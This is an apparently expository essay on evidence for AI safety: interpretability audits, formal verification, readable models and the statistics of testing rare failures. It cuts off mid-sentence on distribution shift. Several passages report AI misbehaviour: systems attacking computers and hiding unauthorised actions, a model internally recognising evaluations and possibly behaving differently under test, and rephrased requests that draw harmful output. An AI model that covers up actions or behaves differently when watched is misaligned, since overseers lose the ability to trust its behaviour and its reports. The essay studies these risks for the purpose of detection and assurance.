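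In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a set, each with two possible answers. When researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of the text as it processes each word, rather than to the model losing track of which answer was correct. Internal features that detect harm were interacting with a feature linked to refusal, which reduced the attention on the correct answer. When the researchers subtracted the refusal feature alone, accuracy rose to 93%.

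This is much better evidence than a correlation, though Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. An intervention can push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. The researchers were also explaining a failure they had set up themselves, whereas the drone's engineers would have to notice a pattern in the missed wires before they could look for its cause in the same way.

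### The return to single neurons

For several years, most researchers thought that taking a network apart neuron by neuron, the obvious approach, wouldn't work. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

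Researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express a model's activations as a mixture of a few features from a much longer list. This looked promising in tiny models. By 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, different teams were getting different lists from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For tasks such as lie detection, the features generally worked no better than simpler methods. Some of the usual quality scores were about as high for untrained networks with random weights.

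In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Researchers can therefore trace a circuit, a group of connected units that together produce some behaviour, without first training a second network. In October Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence. Cammarata had helped to make the cat-and-car neuron famous, but on a second look it seemed to respond to V-shapes. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are "Already Clean"*, explains that it also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes reduce its activation. Cammarata revised the essay at the end of October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars,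 which share the V-shape, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

Cammarata thinks most of the apparent muddle in what neurons respond to comes from neurons that pick up related patterns during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Only someone who knows this history would see how "iy" and "do it yourself" are related.

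The essay's most quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two can signal different things, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general.

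The reaction was mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", and objected that its definition of a single meaning was too loose. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called it a solid contribution, but pointed out that the 90% figure is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's team at OpenAI had interpreted in 2023 in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Cammarata has since re-examined that model with modern AI tools, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the disagreement over what counts as a single meaning matters far more. GPT-2 XL's weights had not changed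 since 2023, so any real gain came from the people and their tools, which is why Humphreys's definition needs to refer to a knower and a time.

Two later studies test the idea more directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does in another Qwen model, then tested whether the descriptions were useful for prediction. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with values guessed from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching them off that such a replacement could repair at best. However, random text is a fairly easy comparison. The description "boats" would separate the passages that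 most activate the *Titanic* neuron from random ones, but it would also wrongly predict that the neuron activates on most other passages about boats.

The same paper reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations on each pass raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But the error was averaged over ordinary text, and a rare failure could depend on weak activations without changing the average much.

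*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looks at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

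That last result makes it harder to repair a network by hand. The drone's engineers might learn what every neuron near the fault responds to and still have to alter dozens of them, each of which also helps to detect branches or people. Knowing what individual neurons respond to also leaves much of the decision rule unknown, because neurons can act in combination. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless by itself but contributes to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, and there are even more combinations of three or more.

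Even the small remainder in Cammarata's audit is large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind, and so about 3.3 million poles, two for each neuron. If 2–4% of the poles are not understood, that is between 65,000 and 130,000, and nobody can rule out in advance that the ones that matter for safety are among them.

### From full explanation to auditing

Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained on 3 December that the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours work that is likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

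Lindsey gives two practical reasons for looking inside a model. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators need to find out why. Newer models also do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates activations into ordinary language. It starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which forces information about the activation into the text. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus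 4.6, auditors used this method and found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a conversation as an evaluation, although it never wrote this. Such cases matter to anyone who relies on test results, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one.

The tool's weakness is that its training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A fluent description can be partly invented and still give the second copy enough information to do its job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, and anyone using the tool for a serious decision would have to do the same.

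Single neurons have proved useful in audits too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden in the models. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a low score on a test of that knowledge would not have revealed. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

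Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as a basis for monitors on its deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For the drone company, such tools would be most useful for finding possible faults to test. If inspection suggested that the detector relies on pylons, the engineers could photograph wires without pylons and measure the miss rate there. They would learn much less from an inspection that found nothing, because nobody knows how often these methods overlook a fault.

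### Proofs about networks

Formal verification offers something stronger than a suspicion. A test runs a network on some inputs, whereas a verifier tries to prove a statement about every input in a set. For image classifiers the statement is usually local robustness. Take a photograph *x* that the network labels correctly as *c*, and consider every image *x′* in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. If *f* is the score that the network gives each label, the verifier has to show that

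*f*₍c₎(*x′*) − *f*₍j₎(*x′*) > 0 for every other label *j* and every such *x′*.

A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible images, too many to test one at a time.

Verifiers work with ranges of values. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes these limits to the next layer and repeats this through the last layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is still above the highest possible score for any other, the verifier has proved that the model gives the right label for every input in the original range.

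But the ranges become too wide. If two units both equal *a*, and a later unit subtracts one from the other, the true answer is always 0. A verifier that records only that each lies between 0.4 and 0.6 will give a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. Better verifiers keep track of how units depend on one another. They also split the problem into cases, because a unit of the form max(0, *z*) is simple once it is known whether *z* is positive. But each split can double the number of cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem for such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

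Verifiers have nevertheless become much more capable. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, the 2023 benchmarks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million. A network's design also affects how hard it is to verify. The transformers in that competition, which share their basic design with language models, had fewer than 100,000 parameters, while the language model Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion.

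Proving that a network behaves correctly requires a precise statement of what it must do, which even unlimited computing power would not provide. The collision-avoidance networks are unusual because engineers can write such statements for them. Their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so a requirement can specify, for instance, how the network must score "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks met some requirements of this kind and found inputs for which they violated others. Nobody can write a comparable requirement for the drone's detector or for pedestrian recognition.

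Local robustness is a rather weak substitute for that missing specification. A detector that outputs "no wire" for every image is perfectly robust. The proof also covers only images close to one photograph. If the drone moves a metre to the left, nearly every pixel may change by more than ε, which would put the new image outside the proof even though it shows the same wire. Engineers usually attempt the proof for each image in a test set and report the share for which they could prove that the correct label is stable, but that share is itself only a frequency measured on a sample.

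A proof that a network is safe may also fail to hold when the network runs on a computer, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to construct images that networks misclassified, even though the images were within limits that a verifier had certified as safe.

A more promising use of proof may be to verify the parts of the system around the detector rather than the detector itself. For instance, engineers can prove that the drone's software follows the rangefinder's written rule whatever the network outputs.

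### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models people can read from the start, which would make much of this effort unnecessary. She criticises the common practice of fitting a simple model to an opaque one and presenting it as an explanation. A simple model that always agreed with the original could replace it, but one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group they are in.

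COMPAS is Rudin's main example. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. A learned list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no new arrest. A judge can check the list against the file in a few seconds and notice a mistyped number. A defendant can see that the list treats young men differently from young women, and object.

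Rudin gives a reason to look for a model that is both accurate and readable. A limited set of data usually allows many different models that perform about equally well, and if this group is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. This doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed for any particular task.

Sullivan discusses a case in which reading a model's rules exposed a mistake. In the 1990s researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. An opaque neural network was the most accurate. But a readable rule-based model, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma were at very low risk. They did die less often, because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers inferred that the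 network had probably learned the same pattern, so they did not use the network, although to Sullivan's knowledge nobody examined it. More test cases from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, since asthma patients in those cases also survived.

A readable model has roughly matched a neural network at predicting pneumonia deaths, which is evidence against the usual reply to Rudin that readable models are less accurate. Those who make this reply add that an avoidable error harms people whether or not anyone can explain it. The earlier pneumonia work seemed to support them, because the neural network scored 0.86 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived, while logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues tested a newer kind of readable model on pneumonia data. It adds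 up a separate curve for each risk factor, plus a few for pairs of factors, and doctors can inspect every curve. It also scored about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest, a strong method that combines hundreds of decision trees.

Broader evidence on tabular data supports the same conclusion. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Sven Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models of this additive kind with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. A bank or court that uses an opaque model on a table of personal records therefore ought to show that it tried a readable one.

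Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing on its own and there are no ready-made columns, such as "age" or "prior offences", to build rules from. One approach, which Rudin helped to develop, classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, and can display the beak or wing it matched. It was almost as accurate as ordinary networks. But a neural network still determines which parts count as similar, and other researchers later used barely visible changes to images to make the model match parts with no visible resemblance. For the drone, an engineer could use such a display to see which stored image of a wire the detector had matched, but not why it had rated the two as similar.

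The trade-off between interpretability and capability is clearer in language models. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. People could then trace complete circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark. At a given size, the sparser models were less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

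## What test results can establish, in numbers

When nobody can read a model's decision rule or prove what the model will do, the evidence for its safety is mostly a count of failures in tests. How much that count can prove depends mainly on how rare failures must be.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose the drone company trains a better obstacle detector and wants to show that it misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 10,000. The engineers test it on 1,000 obstacles and it misses none. This is weak evidence, because a detector that misses 1 in 10,000 would also miss none about 90% of the time, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 would miss none 37% of the time. A test with no misses is good evidence only if a detector that misses 1 in 10,000 would probably have missed at least one obstacle.

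If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The drone company therefore needs a test of 30,000 obstacles without a miss. More generally, a test without failures must last about three times the average gap between failures at the highest acceptable failure rate.

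Reaching 99% confidence takes about 4.6/*p* clean trials, and 50% confidence takes about 0.7/*p*. If the testers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, 95% confidence takes about 4.7/*p* trials, or 6.3/*p* if they tolerate two.

As with the interval for the pedestrian classifier, the 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a supplier submitted 1,000 detectors that were all exactly at the limit, about 50 of them would pass.

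Engineers can run tests of this size for some systems. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) considers safety systems that act only on demand, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Showing at 99% confidence that such a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. Showing that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the main shutdown software at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, but only after the station was licensed.

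The formula depends on four assumptions:

- The trials are independent. Thirty thousand video frames of the same wire are closer to one trial than to 30,000.
- Each kind of case comes up in the test about as often as it will in use.
- The system does not change. Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat a program as new after every repair and count only its failure-free running since then, because there is no limit to the harm a bad repair could do. Retraining a network restarts the count for the same reason.
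- Somebody notices every failure. This is hard when the system itself intervenes. If a car's safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, this doesn't show that braking was necessary, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), even a suspicion that the first assumption, independence between tests, is false eventually undermines the confidence that testers gain from a long run without failures. They would also see such a run if the tests kept repeating one another.

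### Deaths per mile and failures per flight

The amount of testing needed becomes very large when failures are rare and serious, even if all four assumptions hold. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least this safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

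A fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would cause three deaths on average over that distance. A more realistic aim is to estimate the death rate from the deaths that occur. If the testers observe *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would need even more miles to reach the same margin, because they cause fewer deaths per mile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites a calculation that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference could be expected to reach statistical significance.

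Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. A large commercial fleet can cover the distances needed, and Waymo's had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But a company normally builds a fleet of that size by putting it into service.

The blog Driverless Future objects that nobody needs to wait for data on deaths. Minor and fatal crashes are correlated, so a car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones. Minor crashes are also far more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does at least as well on that measure. This evidence is useful and available early, but turning it into a claim about deaths requires an assumption about how many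 injuries a driverless car causes for each death. Among human drivers the ratio is about 70 to 1. It would be very different for a car that never has minor crashes but occasionally fails to recognise an overturned lorry at full speed, and only the missing data on deaths could show this.

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target is not excessive.

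Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. To claim 95% confidence by the 3/*p* rule, testers would need to run the 10,000 copies for about 340 years without a failure.

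Running tests faster than real time helps with some systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to reach the first failure in about 16 months. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, and testers cannot change that rate. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the method of judging results can recognise a failure. Engineers testing a drone's detector, for example, could generate a billion images of wires overnight and still not know how closely they resemble the wires over the city.

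The failure rate usually falls as developers fix faults, but further reductions take more testing because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The rest are harder to find, and fixing each one reduces the failure rate less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from repair data for six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood gives a less extreme example from a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing produced less than a fourfold increase in the time between failures. In one large set of IBM records, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years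 of running.

### What prior evidence can save

The calculations so far have left out what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge by expressing their beliefs about the unknown failure rate as probabilities, then updating them as results arrive. This gives a probability that the system is good enough, which is what most people want to know.

Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no useful prior knowledge, who regards every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the observer's belief about λ a density of *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). A system with rate λ survives a further *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). Averaging over all possible rates gives

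P(no failure for a further *t* hours) = ∫ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify assigning only a 50% chance to another thousand without failure, and about a 9% chance to another ten thousand.

A more optimistic observer can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of the optimism. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours without a failure that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

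A good track record is a common reason for such optimism. Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten products and all ten were extremely reliable. For an observer who started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product will be as good is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. An 8% chance of falling short is far too high for a system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours. The calculation assumes that the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

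Prior evidence helps more when the target is more moderate. Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a partial belief and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case, the other 10% goes to the car being only just worse than a human driver, because that kind of unsafe car is the hardest to tell apart from a safe one. The odds are then 9 to 1 that the car is very safe. To reach 95% confidence, the test has to raise those odds to 19 to 1, roughly doubling them. About 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a very safe car would almost certainly manage that, while a car at the human level would do so slightly less than half the time.

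This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that the classical method requires. But an assessor who starts out only 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9, so the test must multiply those odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. No amount of clean driving could persuade either assessor that the car is more than 100 times safer than people, because the stated belief assigns no probability to anything better.

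This reduction in test miles is also easily lost. If one person dies during testing, even the assessor who started with 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Changing the software can also require more testing. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles and the developer releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing to support the same claim. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million. This is a problem for companies that retrain their networks often, because few could honestly claim to be 99% sure that retraining has made nothing worse.

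The initial 90% also needs a justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety systems that don't use machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Littlewood shows how much such a system could contribute as a backup. Suppose a complex main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 99% chance that its simple backup is perfect, meaning that it never fails. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect, the chance of both failing on a given demand is at most 1 in a million, even if an imperfect backup always fails when the main system does. Each claim is modest enough to support with evidence, but testing the pair directly could not realistically show the combined result. The drone's laser rangefinder might be such a backup for walls and trees, though perhaps not for thin wires.

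Developers can also limit risk by deploying a system in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this for cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at each stage supports stronger predictions about the next. The method depends on good records. They studied logs that record each failure but not whether the system missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Assessors who used these logs could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they tried to be cautious.

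### Asking a language model 10,000 times

Testing a language model is harder because it may answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain people's bank details, to five models trained to behave safely. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, always choosing its highest-scoring token. When it instead drew tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

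The 74% is a share of requests, not of answers. A request with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer will more likely than not produce one within 10,000 tries, so a model could refuse nearly every time and still get a result like this. Another model judged the answers, and if it wrongly flagged 1 acceptable answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests as harmful. Angell and colleagues accept that such judges are fallible. The five models are also small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to the leading systems. But the experiment does show that checking one answer per question is a weak test.

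However, an answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples to measure, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). Only about ten of those samples would contain the answer.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events. They draw answers from a less safe variant of the model, in which harmful answers are more common, and then correct for the difference. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the variant gives it with probability *q*(*x*), each harmful answer counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. The method suits language models because they assign a probability to every token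 they might write, so anyone with access to both models can calculate the ratio.

Suppose every harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the variant than from the original model. The tester draws 500 answers from the variant and finds 50 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/1,000, so the total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000 for the original. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably have contained no harmful ones.

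In the experiments, this method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the brute-force sampling used only 10,000 answers per request, so it could not confirm estimates much below 1 in 10,000, and some of the reported estimates are smaller than 1 in a billion. The method also works badly if the variant misbehaves in different ways from the original. If the original sometimes gives a harmful answer that the variant almost never gives, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

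The estimates also changed greatly with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rephrasings. A precise estimate for a single wording is therefore of little use for predicting how the model will behave with the public.

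Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, so they don't need a less safe variant. Their method pauses at intervals to compare the unfinished answers, copies those that seem more likely to end badly, and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. For instance, it might replace one unfinished answer with a weight of 1/100 with ten copies, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average even if the method selects the wrong answers to copy, though poor choices make it less precise. Testers can also reuse the same samples if they change their definition of harm.

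Very small probabilities remain difficult to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in small models. Some existing methods often found no examples and returned exactly zero, while another tended to overestimate. They argue that the choice of method should depend on how serious each kind of error would be. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer a method that overestimates, because an estimate of zero could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

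### Forecasting from the worst questions

Even a perfect estimate for every test question would not cover the questions users will ask later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst of these will be. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a shorter record.

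Jones and colleagues measure the probability that the model gives the unwanted answer to each test question. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that this probability reaches on only one question in *n*. They assume that, for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* divides it by the same factor. The points on a graph of −log(−log *Q*) against log *n* then lie on a straight line. They fit this line to the ten worst test questions and extend it to larger *n*.

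Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the unwanted answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who asked each of 1,000 test questions once would probably not see the unwanted answer, but could use these probabilities to forecast that one of 100,000 questions will produce it a tenth of the time.

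Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts of the worst question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. They mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate but only a proxy for the probability of useful instructions. Importance sampling can provide a better measure. Angell and colleagues applied extreme value theory to their own estimates for 7,725 rephrased requests, and used 30% of them to forecast the worst risk among the rest fairly accurately.

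These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions. Going from a thousand test questions to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and a line fitted to ten points may be badly wrong at that scale. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments but could not check this. They also assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model will adapt their questions to it. If a model misbehaves only under some rare condition that no test question comes close to, the ten worst questions contain no sign of it.

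### A million uses a day

Whether a failure rate is acceptable also depends on how often people use the system. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use will happen once a day on average if people use the system a million times a day. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and at that volume the same failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

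By the 3/*p* rule, testers can show that a system fails less than once a day on average if it handles three days' worth of use without a failure. Testers would have to check 3 million answers for the system with a million uses a day, and 7.5 billion for ChatGPT.

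## Why tested reliability may not hold in use

Even if the testers check three million answers and find no failures, their 3/*p* bound still depends on independent trials, realistic test cases, an unchanged system and somebody noticing any failures. Any of these assumptions can be false without anyone cheating or miscalculating.

### Checking the assumptions

The economist Aris Spanos argues that a statistical conclusion is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, and that researchers seldom check them. *Revisiting the Replication Crisis and the Untrustworthiness of Empirical Evidence* (Spanos, 2025) compares two sets of 100 measurements with averages of 3.208 and 3.195 and nearly the same 95% intervals. But in one set, each value tends to resemble the one before it. Spanos checks for this by counting the unbroken runs in each set. Independent data should give about 51 runs, but the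 set with related values has only 32, while the other has 50.

In the set with 32 runs, about 58% of each value's departure from the average carries over to the next value. By the usual formula for such series, the set's 100 measurements contain about as much information about the average as 26 independent ones, so the interval should be roughly twice as wide. Spanos mentions a much worse case, in which a test that is supposed to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time actually rejects it 97% of the time.

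Spanos (2021), in *Statistical modeling and inference in the era of Data Science*, criticizes machine learning researchers for usually assuming, without testing, that their cases are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Splitting the data into training and test sets may improve predictions, but Spanos denies that it makes the conclusions reliable. Spanos uses "statistical adequacy" only for models whose assumptions hold for the data, which is different from having an error rate shown to be below an agreed limit.

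This criticism is too strong for a well-run test. Spanos is mostly concerned with economic records, which nobody drew at random. If testers draw images at random from a year of recorded drives, the random drawing makes the cases independent, whatever patterns the drives contain. But the bound then covers only that year of drives. The statistician Ronald Fisher, on whose work Spanos builds, asked in 1922, "Of what population is this a random sample?" A car company wants to know about next year, but it can't sample drives that haven't happened yet.

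Dominitz and Manski (2024) therefore want evaluators to consider the different populations a model might be applied to, including futures that don't look like the past. Checks on the existing data cannot replace this. In *Error and Inference* (2011), a reviewer of a book to which Spanos contributed could not see how such checks would detect every departure from a model's assumptions. A runs test, for instance, won't reveal that the images contain hardly any snow.

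### When the mix of cases changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a system's test and the cases it meets in use. Suppose a pedestrian classifier mislabels 1% of images of clear streets and 30% of images with snow. If a share *r* of the images contain snow, the overall error rate is

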